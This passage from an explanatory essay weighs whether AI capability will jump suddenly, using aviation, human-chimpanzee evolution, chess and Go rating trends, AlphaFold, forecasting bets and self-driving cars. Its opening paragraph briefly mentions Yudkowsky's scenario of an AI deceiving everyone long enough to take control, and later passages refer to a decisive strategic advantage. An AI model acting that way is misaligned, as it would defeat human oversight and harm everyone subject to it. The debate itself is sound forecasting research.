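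Christiano's premise fits aviation as a whole better. There were gaps of every width to cross, so each increase in range made a few more routes possible, and the total usefulness of aeroplanes could grow gradually even though the record on any one route might jump. The same would be true of AI if its value were spread over jobs of many lengths, but not if one very long or difficult job mattered far more than the rest, such as running a whole research programme without human help or, in Yudkowsky's example, deceiving everyone for long enough to take control.

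## Humans and chimpanzees: a large difference in power from a small difference in brains

Nobody knows how much AI would have to improve before its capability jumped, but evolution has produced general intelligence once, and how it did so may offer a clue. Humans and chimpanzees diverged roughly six million years ago, a short time in animal evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, and they control how much forest is left for chimpanzees. If such a small change to a brain can add so much power, perhaps a small change to an AI can too.

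AI Impacts called this argument "hominid variation", and Christiano thought it was the best argument for a fast takeoff. He agreed that if an early AGI was like a chimpanzee, it would not be very useful, and a fast takeoff would probably follow. He also agreed that the comparison would be strong evidence against his view if evolution had mainly been selecting for skill with technology. Three times the computing power and a little fine-tuning would then seem enough to make an AI radically more powerful. In the years before 2018, the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year, so developers would have needed only about six months to triple them.

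### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's reply was that evolution had been selecting for something else:

1. When a process selects for some quality, that quality tends to improve smoothly. Other qualities can change very suddenly.
2. Evolution selects for individuals that leave more descendants. It cannot look ahead to the skills that will matter many generations later.
3. Making tools, doing science and sharing knowledge do little for the number of offspring an individual chimpanzee has. An animal that passes on what it knows hardly benefits, even if its group would eventually gain a great deal.
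4. Simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for a long time. If conditions changed and the skills began to pay, they could then improve very fast.
5. Developers choose AI systems for their usefulness, so they will look for such changes from the start, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

If this is right, the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would look nothing like a chimpanzee, because developers would have designed it to do useful work. Christiano thought such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

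He also argued that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. If someone thinks evolution had at least a 30 percent chance of producing a jump like this even if intelligence improves smoothly, then by Bayes' rule, seeing the jump can multiply their odds that intelligence comes in jumps by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A person who started at 20 percent could end no higher than 45 percent. Yudkowsky answered that theories built to explain away a few awkward facts should often get little prior probability. If the chance were 3 percent instead of 30, the same person could end as high as 89 percent.

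### Whether culture would have helped chimpanzees

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply. He focused on culture, meaning knowledge that individuals learn from one another and build on, because nearly all intellectual work depends on it. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that AI researchers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their systems. As Ngo read it, Christiano's reply depends on both claims being true.

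Ngo thought chimpanzees had fairly good general and social skills but seriously lacked cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can pronounce words, have nothing like a primitive language. He considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate | What it suggests about AI |
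| --- | --- | --- |
| It is not very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness may jump once the other skills are in place |
| It would be useful, but evolution did not select for it directly | 45% | Christiano's reply holds |
| It is too complex for them to acquire | 15% | New skills may come quickly once the simpler ones exist |

The way language works gives the second explanation some support. A speaker needs a listener, the listener risks being deceived, and neither can count on the other to reciprocate. But animals have overcome similar obstacles to altruism, often by starting with close relatives. Ngo found it odd that chimpanzees had evolved some altruistic behaviour but not a primitive culture, if culture would have helped them even more. He still gave this explanation the most weight, because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills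 if someone bred them for it over a few thousand years.

For the first explanation, Ngo relied on work by the biologists Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy skills. Suppose one animal teaches a skill to another, which teaches a third, and so on, and each learner copies it correctly with probability *p*. The chain ends at the first failure. The expected number of animals that ever have the skill, including the first, is 1 / (1 − p), which is also the formula for the total number of neutrons in a nuclear pile when k is below 1.

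| Chance of copying correctly | Expected length of the chain | Chance the skill survives 50 copyings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 20 | 8% |
| 99% | 100 | 61% |

A small improvement in copying, from 90 to 95 percent success, doubles how long a skill lasts and gives later animals twice as long to improve on it. Ngo took this as a sign that culture may become useful abruptly as a species gets better at copying.

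How abruptly the chain of transmission lengthens depends on how the error rate falls. If the rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent in steps of one percentage point, the first five steps double the chain from 10 to 20, and the next four lengthen it to 100. If the rate halves at regular intervals, the chain doubles at regular intervals. A sharper threshold, like that of a nuclear pile, appears when each animal has several pupils. If each animal has two pupils and a 45 percent chance of teaching each one successfully, it passes the skill to 0.9 others on average, and the skill dies out. At 55 percent, the average is 1.1, and the skill can spread through the population.

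One reader objected that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so a species could cross the threshold for one skill long before the other, and the number of skills it can pass on might grow gradually. Ngo called this a good point, but thought accurate copying probably mattered more when skills build on one another.

### Whether developers will look in the right place

Even if evolution missed something simple, AI researchers might too. Ngo gave the example of the field's neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on the limits of simple networks. He doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

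Ngo also questioned whether developers really select for usefulness, because training can optimize only what they can measure. They may train a system on easily measured tasks that seem to need intelligence and hope the skills carry over, as OpenAI did when it trained the language model GPT-3 to predict text. Useful abilities would then be side effects, as technology was a side effect of evolution, and some might appear suddenly. Christiano accepted that abilities often appear suddenly within a single training run, but he did not think this happens across the field as a whole. Ngo agreed that it had not happened across the field yet, but expected it to become more of a problem as AI systems became more general.

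Ngo gave one reason to expect smoother progress even if researchers overlook big ideas. People can make up for what an AI can't do, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself, so even a brilliant skill may be worth little to an animal that is poor at finding food.

A reader multiplied Ngo's two estimates, 0.5 and 0.3, to get a 15 percent chance that Christiano's argument holds, if it needs both answers to be yes. The reader asked why Ngo had nevertheless moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. Ngo replied that his post was four levels down in an argument. The first level was the claim that AI will improve itself very fast, the second was the human example supporting that claim, the third was Christiano's rebuttal of the example, and the fourth was Ngo's reply to the rebuttal. At each level Ngo became less confident that he was still arguing about the right thing, so winning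 at the fourth could not change his view of the first very much.

The 85 percent figure also assumes that the answers to the two questions are independent, but Ngo thought the questions were closely related. His estimates imply anything from a 70 to a 100 percent chance that at least one answer is no, depending on how the answers are related. If Christiano's reply failed, the human example would again be evidence for a jump, but that would not make a jump in AI 85 percent likely.

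Rohin Shah doubted that Ngo was asking the right questions. He said that evolution had obviously found changes that made an ape much better at culture, and that if those changes were simple, AI researchers might come across something similar, which would support Yudkowsky's argument. Ngo explained that by "simple" he meant changes that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. He proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected their progress to be much more continuous than human evolution was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting it to be about as continuous.

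Shah thought continuous progress depended on what a process selects for, regardless of how skillfully it selects. Even if developers were as clumsy as evolution, he would expect continuous progress if they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness. He compared evolution to a physicist who one day needs abstract algebra and learns it quickly after years of studying related mathematics. A graph of the physicist's skill at algebra would show a jump, but only because the physicist had been trying to learn physics. Shah's answer works well against the claim that people are careless, but less well against Ngo's worry about training, because training may select for the wrong thing.

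### What biologists have found

Laland and Seed (2021) reviewed research on memory, tools, problem-solving, social understanding and communication in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*. They found no single trait that is unique to humans and explains human success on its own. People are unusually good at many things, and each ability helps the others to develop. The gap between humans and other animals is often smaller than one might expect. For example, until they are eight or nine, children do not seem to outdo other flexible tool users at making a tool unaided, such as a hook from a piece of wire, a task that a crow has managed.

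Much of the difference in power comes from accumulated knowledge. European explorers who got lost without local know-how often failed to survive in places where other people lived comfortably. Laland and Seed also thought that humans would have looked less exceptional 50,000 years ago, when their brains were already about as large as they are today. This supports AI Impacts' earlier suggestion that humans might owe their success more to sharing innovations than to vastly superior individual minds.

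Biology still matters, because apes raised by people do better than other apes but remain far behind humans. Human and chimpanzee brains also differ in more than size. Laland and Seed listed humans' larger share of neocortex, more connections in the prefrontal cortex and longer period of development, and they noted that hundreds of human genes show signs of recent selection and major changes in activity in the brain. Describing the difference as "three times the computing power and a little fine-tuning" probably understates how much evolution changed the brain.

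Part of their account poses a problem for Christiano's argument. They described a loop in which accurate learning from others made skills such as tool use more valuable to the individual and its relatives. Those skills brought richer food, which could support a larger brain. If so, individuals in the human line benefited considerably from culture, and evolution selected for it over a long period. Christiano can still say that the selection pressure changed when this loop began, but his theory then predicts fairly smooth progress afterwards.

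The evidence on how suddenly human technology advanced is mixed. In 2024 the anthropologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault compared the number of steps needed to make stone tools over the past 3.3 million years. The tools became only a little more complex for most of that time, and much more complex from about 600,000 years ago. This change was sharp compared with what came before, but it was still spread over thousands of generations.

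Chimpanzees also seem to have more of the basis for culture than researchers once thought. In another 2024 experiment, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a puzzle box containing peanuts, and none of them opened it in three months. After the team taught one animal in each of two groups to open it, 14 others learned how. The result counts against Ngo's third explanation, at least for simple skills, but does not explain why chimpanzees have built so little on the skills they can copy.

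The argument also rests on a single pair of species. In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum user asked whether cleverer animals generally dominate the others around them. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but leopards still hunt them. So more intelligence does not reliably bring more power, and the human case may depend on something that does not accompany most increases in intelligence.

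### The designs that evolution came across

Yudkowsky thought Christiano had missed what the human case shows. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced humans, so he argued that designs like the human mind must be reachable by a process that adds a few genes at a time. Our ancestors' brains evolved for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another, yet the same kind of brain can learn the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed for a nuclear power station. Yudkowsky concluded that a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind can make a great many subjects learnable at once. He asked why no ape can drive a car with only ten times as many accidents as a person, since driving does not seem to need much abstract thought.

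He accepted that progress might look somewhat different when developers aim for generality. In 2021 he described GPT-3 and MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as covering a wide range of tasks shallowly. He also found it plausible that the first truly general AI would be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But its developers could then give it a hundred times as much computing power, and he saw no reason to expect several years of economic growth from the weaker version first.

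Evolution produced human minds, but that doesn't show that the steps just before them were useless. Living species give a misleading picture of those steps, because the intermediate species are extinct. Laland and Seed wrote that our ancestors would have seemed less exceptional before the other human species died out. *Homo erectus* made handaxes and spread across much of Asia, and Neanderthals hunted large animals and used fire. These species had far less effect on the world than modern humans, but nobody had bred them for useful work.

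It is also unclear when the important innovation happened. In a later discussion, Ajeya Cotra understood Yudkowsky to place it well before the split from chimpanzees, in some change that allowed the brains of primates or birds to grow more effectively. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had studied the same question, cited evidence for such a change. Brain mass rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates, so ten times as many neurons makes a rodent's brain about 40 times heavier but a primate's only about 13 times heavier. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has more than three times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex as a capybara's 76-gram brain.

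Cotra asked why the equivalent step in AI should still be in the future. It might already have happened, with the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the standard method of training them. If so, making networks larger already makes them more capable, and researchers can do this a little at a time. Yudkowsky's case for a future jump depends on another innovation of similar importance, and the biology gives little indication of when that would come.

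### Differences between people

Another version of the argument compares people with one another. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes Yudkowsky's picture, in which the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny. An AI that climbed this scale steadily would spend a long time below human level and then pass the whole human range almost at once. A reader of Christiano's essay gave the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as other people's but who was far better at developing technology.

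Christiano agreed that the comparison between von Neumann and most people was somewhat harder to answer, because evolution has come closer to selecting humans for technical ability than it did with chimpanzees. But what the comparison implies for AI depends on why people differ. If most people carry many slightly harmful mutations and von Neumann carried few, developers can learn little from it about how hard it is to improve a mind, because damage can leave a brain at any level from genius to coma. If people differ because their brains make different trade-offs between abilities, developers would learn something only if AI faces the same trade-offs.

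He did not think brain size could explain much of the difference. By Shulman's figures, its correlation with measures of cognitive ability is about 0.3 to 0.4, so the two share only 9 to 16 percent of their variation (the square of the correlation). This weakens the "brain scaling" argument on AI Impacts' list, which relies on slightly larger brains bringing much greater ability.

Christiano also compared intelligence with running. He worked out that a runner about as far above average as he took von Neumann to be in intelligence was roughly 50 percent faster than the average runner. He then looked up how long each 50 percent increase in the land speed record had taken. The record rose from 40 miles per hour in 1898 to 60 in 1899 and 90 in 1904, and reached 450 in 1964 after four more such increases. The gaps were shorter than he had expected, and he admitted that the analogy seemed to undermine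 his point, though he no longer thought the analogy was a good one.

Chess supports the 2018 argument better. The writer Magnus Vinding pointed out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997, with about a million times as much computing power by the end. A beginner's rating is around 300, the highest human rating is 2,882, and one estimate for the best possible player is about 3,600. The human range is more than three times as wide as the gap above it. But chess has a ceiling, which is perfect play. Scientific research may have a much higher ceiling, in which case the human range could be a small part of the scale.

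Even when people's test scores span a wide range, a small difference in ability can sharply change what someone can achieve. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* uses Einstein to argue that being slightly better than everyone else at seeing deep connections can make some research problems much faster to solve. That could make the first AI to surpass the best human scientists unusually valuable. But an AI just below their level would still be very valuable, because the best scientists are few and hard to copy.

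### Learning from everything people already know

Lukas Gloor, who was sympathetic to the idea of a fast takeoff, separated how much someone can do now from how much they could learn. A Stone Age baby raised in a modern family might well become an ordinary adult, while its parents, born with much the same potential, would struggle with modern life. In 2019 Gloor suggested that an AI's potential to learn might cross a threshold. A system that cannot tell good ideas from bad ones gets little out of the internet, but a slightly better one might pick out the most useful material, learn from it how to learn, and rapidly pull ahead.

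He imagined giving copies of himself the internet and a thousand years of subjective time to read it. He doubted that 12-year-old copies would produce anything useful, but thought 19-year-old copies had some chance of producing extremely valuable research. He thought the change between those ages might be sudden, because a group either can or cannot organise its work and notice when its plan is failing. But he called this highly speculative and granted that the change might be gradual. Christiano's argument about incentives also applies, since a developer with the equivalent of a 15-year-old would have every reason to see what it could do with the same internet access and some supervision from adults.

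Vinding thought the comparison with chimpanzees misleads people because it treats a one-off change as one in a series of similar steps. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one, and from never improving on their ancestors' tools to doing so constantly. AI can extend language, science and technology, but nobody can invent them for the first time again. He also stressed that most of this change happened between early and modern humans, through culture, and so is weak evidence of what improving a single machine would do. One of his supporting examples, that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, is out of date. Laland and Seed report that students clearly outperformed the chimpanzee behind this claim once they had practised as much as it had.

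His argument also allows that AI may have firsts of its own. People pass on their knowledge slowly and with mistakes, whereas a computer can copy everything a trained AI has learned without error, so *p* in the copying formula is 1 and the chain never ends. But AI has had this advantage from the beginning. Better copying could set off a sudden change in humans because they became powerful after they learned to copy well. Software developers could already make perfect copies of programs when the programs were not very clever, and they can train a new system on much of what people have written down. A sudden change in AI would therefore have to come from something other than passing knowledge on, such as a sharp improvement in the ability to add to it.

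## AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold: whether well-funded AI projects broke the trend

The two sides also argued about the record of AI itself, a closer comparison than apes or aeroplanes. They disagreed most about three programs from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that Robin Hanson's expectation of smooth progress in areas like Go had been refuted. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was greatly overestimating how far the game programs had departed from the trend (Yudkowsky and Christiano).

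### What a rating measures

Games suit this argument because players have ratings. In the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, the gap between two ratings predicts the result. If the stronger player is *d* points ahead, then

stronger player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. In Go, where draws are rare, the expected score is the chance of winning.

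| Gap in points | Stronger player's expected score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Every additional 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Only differences between ratings within the same game are meaningful, so a chess rating cannot be compared with a Go rating.

### Chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) tests chess programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware, over thousands of games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the best SSDF rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the usual rate. Ratings have risen by roughly 40 to 50 points a year over the long run, so a jump that large would have required a program to score more than 90 percent against the previous champion.

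The largest departure from the line was much smaller. The case study puts it at four years of progress in 2008, and AI Impacts' February 2018 review at a bit over five years in 2007. SSDF had moved some programs to a faster computer just as a new version of Rybka, then the leading program, overtook the old version. The average program on the list gained 120 points at that time, roughly what the new computer contributed. Two other rating lists kept their old hardware and still rose sharply, so Rybka was itself a large improvement.

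Neural networks did not change the rate of progress in computer chess much either. Adrien (2024), in an article on the SSDF list of chess program ratings, describes the list's progress as linear up to 2024. The two best programs, LC0 and Stockfish, were four points apart at nearly 3,600, so the leader could expect to score 50.6 percent against the other. LC0 is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Stockfish relies more on fast calculation but has also used a small neural network since 2020.

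These accounts all depend on the SSDF rating list. AI Impacts took the ratings from Wikipedia without checking them, and Our World in Data (2024) publishes a similar series, partly copied by hand from a video. The list also leaves out the two best-funded chess projects, Deep Blue and AlphaZero. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips, and DeepMind never released AlphaZero.

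In a September 2021 discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky guessed that chess ratings would rise a little faster with Deep Blue, level off, and then jump with DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. The rating list can't show Deep Blue's effect, but it is evidence against a lasting jump from AlphaZero. If AlphaZero's method had put chess ten years ahead, LC0, which uses that method, should have raised ratings across the whole list.

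Chess players had been buying chess computers and programs since the 1970s, so many developers were competing to improve their programs' SSDF ratings. Christiano would therefore expect smooth progress in a field like chess.

### How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and no program beat the world's top-ranked player until AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie in May 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* gives both dates. Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the number of extra pieces the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even.

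Christiano estimated the jump from ratings that DeepMind had published. He believed that the best programs had improved by about one stone, or 200 Elo points, a year from 1980 to 2015. In 2012 they played like strong amateurs. By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without studying human games, was about 3,200 points stronger than the 2012 program. With AI Impacts' formula, the size of the jump is

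3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years

Christiano then subtracted at least two years because AlphaGo Zero used more computing power while playing. He also thought DeepMind's ratings exaggerated the gap, since they came partly from games between versions of the same program. A gap of 3,200 points implies that the older program would win one game in 100 million, which nobody could check directly. He first estimated about five years, then seven to nine, and finally about ten.

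The result is sensitive to both of the numbers in the formula.

| Earlier progress, points per year | Jump if the gain was 3,200 points | Jump if the gain was 2,600 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 16 years | 12 years |
| 200 | 11 years | 8 years |
| 250 | 8 years | 5 years |

The estimate of the earlier rate of progress is the less reliable of the two. David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs, warned that ratings from before programs began playing on a public Go server are poor, because few programs had entered human tournaments. The hardware also varied. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that one event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors for its match in October 2015. A graph that includes both therefore partly reflects how much people were willing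 to spend on a match.

On these figures, AlphaGo Zero is close to the ten-year threshold at which AI Impacts starts to count a discontinuity, and far below the thousands of years it found for nuclear weapons. But Go programs had been improving unusually fast. At the rate of progress in chess, a gain of 3,200 points in five years would have been a jump of about 60 to 75 years. AlphaGo Zero's advance therefore looks more impressive when measured by its margin over the older program than when measured in years of progress.

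Most of the jump also came after the result that surprised people most. Yudkowsky recalled being most shocked by the news that the first AlphaGo had beaten a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015. Christiano put that version four or five stones above the programs of 2012, about what the old trend predicted, and attributed one of those stones to more computing power. Most of the departure from the trend came over the next two years, as DeepMind turned its prototype into AlphaGo Zero. Christiano later said he had understated how much of the gap came from reaching the level of Lee Sedol, the champion AlphaGo beat in March 2016, so early progress may have been faster than this suggests.

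Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in stones because he suspected that someone had looked back for a unit that made the past seem predictable. He thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano replied that his stones were just fixed amounts of Elo, and that the graph of earlier progress had existed before AlphaGo did. That answers the charge of choosing the unit in hindsight, but it doesn't show that anyone used the graph to forecast AlphaGo. Expert forecasters gave AlphaGo about a 20 percent chance of beating Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky did not disagree with them at the time. Christiano thought that AlphaGo was easy to see coming once an earlier paper had shown how well neural networks could choose moves. Yudkowsky said he would be impressed if Christiano had predicted anything like it.

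Yudkowsky predicted that AI would cross the range of human ability faster and faster in one field after another, as he thought it had in Go compared with chess. Christiano said that the climb from strong amateur to the best human had taken decades in both games. His own figures for Go do not fit this, since the best programs played at a strong amateur level in 2012 and AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in 2017. He agreed, though, that from then on AI would usually take years rather than decades to cross the range.

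### One programmer against a laboratory

Christiano attributed the jump in Go to how little anyone had spent on the problem before DeepMind's well-funded project. A single programmer had written most of Zen, one of the strongest programs before AlphaGo, while DeepMind was a large laboratory with far more people and computers. He expected big jumps mainly in areas where few people work, and he pointed out that translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, which many people were working on, had advanced gradually over a long time.

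How far a newcomer can advance a field depends on how much work has already gone into it. Suppose, for example, that each doubling of the total effort put into a problem adds 300 points to the best rating. If a lone programmer has spent 10 years on it and a laboratory adds 310 person-years, the total doubles five times and the rating rises by 1,500 points. If the field had already put in 10,000 person-years, the same laboratory would increase the total by about 3 percent and gain 13 points. Christiano expected the field that produces AGI to be like the second case, after trillions of dollars of research.

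AI Impacts' study of AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, gives this explanation some support. AlexNet changed many researchers' minds about neural networks, even though AI Impacts found that it was less than ten years ahead of the trend in errors. However, the contest had only two years of earlier results, too few to establish a reliable trend.

Yudkowsky disputed the imaginary case's assumption that everyone's effort adds up in the same way. By his account, AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it added very little to earlier AI technology. He pointed out that companies were already investing billions in better software, but this spending did nothing to smooth progress in Go because no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's computers was trying to build anything like AlphaGo.

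Christiano accepted this last point but thought it supported his view. Nobody had much to gain from a better Go program, so it isn't surprising that nobody had paid for one. To expect the same of AGI, Yudkowsky would have to believe that people will also fail to work on something that could give them a decisive strategic advantage.

### AlphaFold 2

Yudkowsky's second example, AlphaFold, is harder to explain by a lack of interest. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and biologists want to know the shape because it largely determines what the protein does. Finding it by experiment can be slow and expensive. DeepMind entered AlphaFold in the field's prediction contest in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 in 2020. Yudkowsky said that the first version shocked specialists and the second shocked them again. He thought that AlphaFold 2, unlike the first version, was good enough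 to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape.

He thought DeepMind got ahead because only it knew how to combine so many known techniques in one complicated system. If he was right about the two versions, the slightly worse one came first, as Christiano's argument requires, but it was much less useful, so usefulness may have crossed a threshold between them.

Christiano's answer was weak. He said he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people had been working on the problem, and guessed that its value was fairly small. In 2024 two of its developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, so scientists did not consider it a minor result. But the prize does not measure economic value, and sales figures can't either, because DeepMind made AlphaFold 2's predictions free to use.

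The two sides' readings also depend on how the field is defined. If it is predicting protein shapes by computer, university groups with modest budgets did most of the work, which left room for a rich laboratory to make rapid gains. But the field could also include finding protein shapes by any method, which governments and drug companies had funded for decades. AI Impacts' rule favours this broader definition, because under it an important advance should also show up in an older and broader measure. The natural measure would be the cost of learning one more protein's shape to a given accuracy. A large, sudden fall in that cost would be a real problem for Christiano's view, but a better score in the contest is only indirect evidence of such a fall.

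### Playing several games, and learning faster

AI Impacts listed an argument as "Awesome AlphaZero" and left it open. It concerns how many different games a single program can master, rather than how strong the program is at chess or Go. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction when he noted that DeepMind had wanted simpler code that could do more things, since researchers were no longer much interested in chess itself.

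AI Impacts argued that one jump among many smoother trends would be little help in predicting where the next would occur. But a large jump on a measure people had already been trying to improve would raise its estimate of the chance of a sudden jump to AGI by more than the single case seemed to justify. Such a jump would suggest that people who expected sudden progress had good reasons, even if they had not managed to explain them.

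Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, thought that a search for jumps of this kind missed the main disagreement. He said in 2018 that nobody was claiming AlphaZero had improved in sudden leaps during its training. But DeepMind had rebuilt the design rather than just giving the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol a little more training, and the new system learned much faster. Soares expected the biggest gains in AI to come from new systems like this one, rather than from gradual improvements to old ones. He thought one of them might surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon, soon after its builders got it working.

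Grace replied that she usually used "discontinuity" to mean that one system was much better than the one before it. She did not see why a sudden improvement in training would matter unless it produced such a gap between systems, and in that case she thought the discussion should be about the gap.

Suppose the best Go program has a rating of 3,000 and the record has been rising by 200 points a year. A new design starts from zero and gains 1,000 points per day of training, so it matches the record in three days. If it stops improving at 3,100, the field has gained six months of progress, compared with ten years if it stops at 5,000. The learning curve is equally steep in both cases, so Grace was right that steepness alone doesn't make a discontinuity. But steepness determines how long anyone has to notice a large jump. In the second case, the developers would have about two days between matching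 the old record and setting one ten years ahead of it.

Christiano expects people to see a new design gaining on the old one while it is still worse. This depends on somebody building small or early versions first. Few people were working on Go, so there were few to build such versions.

### Two tests after the event

Yudkowsky and Christiano knew that hindsight could distort arguments about past cases, so in late 2021 they looked for a future event to bet on. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano first said under 4 percent and later 8 percent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

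The result favours Yudkowsky by only about two to one on their final figures, so someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky's view about a 67 percent chance. Christiano had also said that automated proof was hard to forecast because it had received little investment and still had easy gains left, so a surprise there is only weak evidence against his view of crowded fields.

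The other test supported Christiano's view. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a new program that had learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had needed 20 billion frames, or 200 million in a more efficient version that replayed past frames. Yudkowsky first said that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". But MuZero had also reached higher scores with its additional training. Gwern estimated that the more efficient version would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play equally well, though EfficientZero's developers had not measured this.

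Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so he did not find another fourfold gain shocking. He also doubted that DeepMind had been trying hard to learn Atari games from so little play. Soon afterwards DeepMind published a similar method, and its paper barely mentioned performance after so little play. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary progress in software, and conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", meaning that this was slight evidence for Christiano's view.

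Christiano said he would have been much more surprised if the Atari paper had turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work, because a small group would then have beaten much larger and better-funded teams at something valuable. He accepted that his whole argument relies on this not happening with AGI. He estimated that language model research in 2021 was a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the semiconductor industry, and he expected the work that leads to AGI to be far more crowded than that. If AGI comes from a field as neglected as computer Go was in 2014, his argument gives no reason to expect the first version to be only a little better than what came before.

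## Self-driving cars: a partly able system that was hard to put to use

Christiano named self-driving cars as a field where many people were working and progress was gradual. Companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on them, so neglect can't explain their history, though it may explain computer Go's. They are also a test of the second step of his argument, that a slightly worse system would have almost the same effect, because software could handle most driving years before cars could safely run without a driver.

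### What each stage earns or saves

With driver assistance, a person drives and the software helps. Automatic emergency braking, for example, stops the car if the driver reacts too late. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, found that the feature roughly halves rear-end crashes. Mobileye, a leading supplier of cameras and chips for driver assistance, had sales of about $2.1 billion in 2023.

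In supervised driving, the software steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over at once. Tesla has charged as much as $15,000 for its version. Supervised driving saves the driver effort but no time. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported little evidence that such systems prevent crashes.

The largest American driverless service is Waymo, which sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that the Alphabet division containing Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures are a rough guide to Waymo itself, because the division includes other businesses and its sales grew only 8 percent in a year when Waymo's California rides grew by about half.

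A system that does most of the driving can still raise a taxi company's costs. Suppose a driver costs $25 an hour, the car costs $10, and self-driving equipment adds $5. A taxi with a supervising driver then costs $40 an hour instead of $35, even if the software does 99.9 percent of the driving. The company saves money only once the remaining 0.1 percent no longer requires a driver in the car. If it then needs only $2 an hour of remote help, the cost falls to $17. Private owners, by contrast, were going to sit in the car anyway, so they may pay for anything that makes the journey easier or safer.

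### From 2018 to 2026

Waymo began charging for rides near Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, mostly with an employee behind the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles in early 2023, and the total had reached 271 million by the end of June 2026. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 a week in April 2025. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities at the start of September, and Hong counted 15 at the end of October.

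Other companies gave up. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had funded, closed in October 2022. A year later in San Francisco, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise then halted its driverless service everywhere. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

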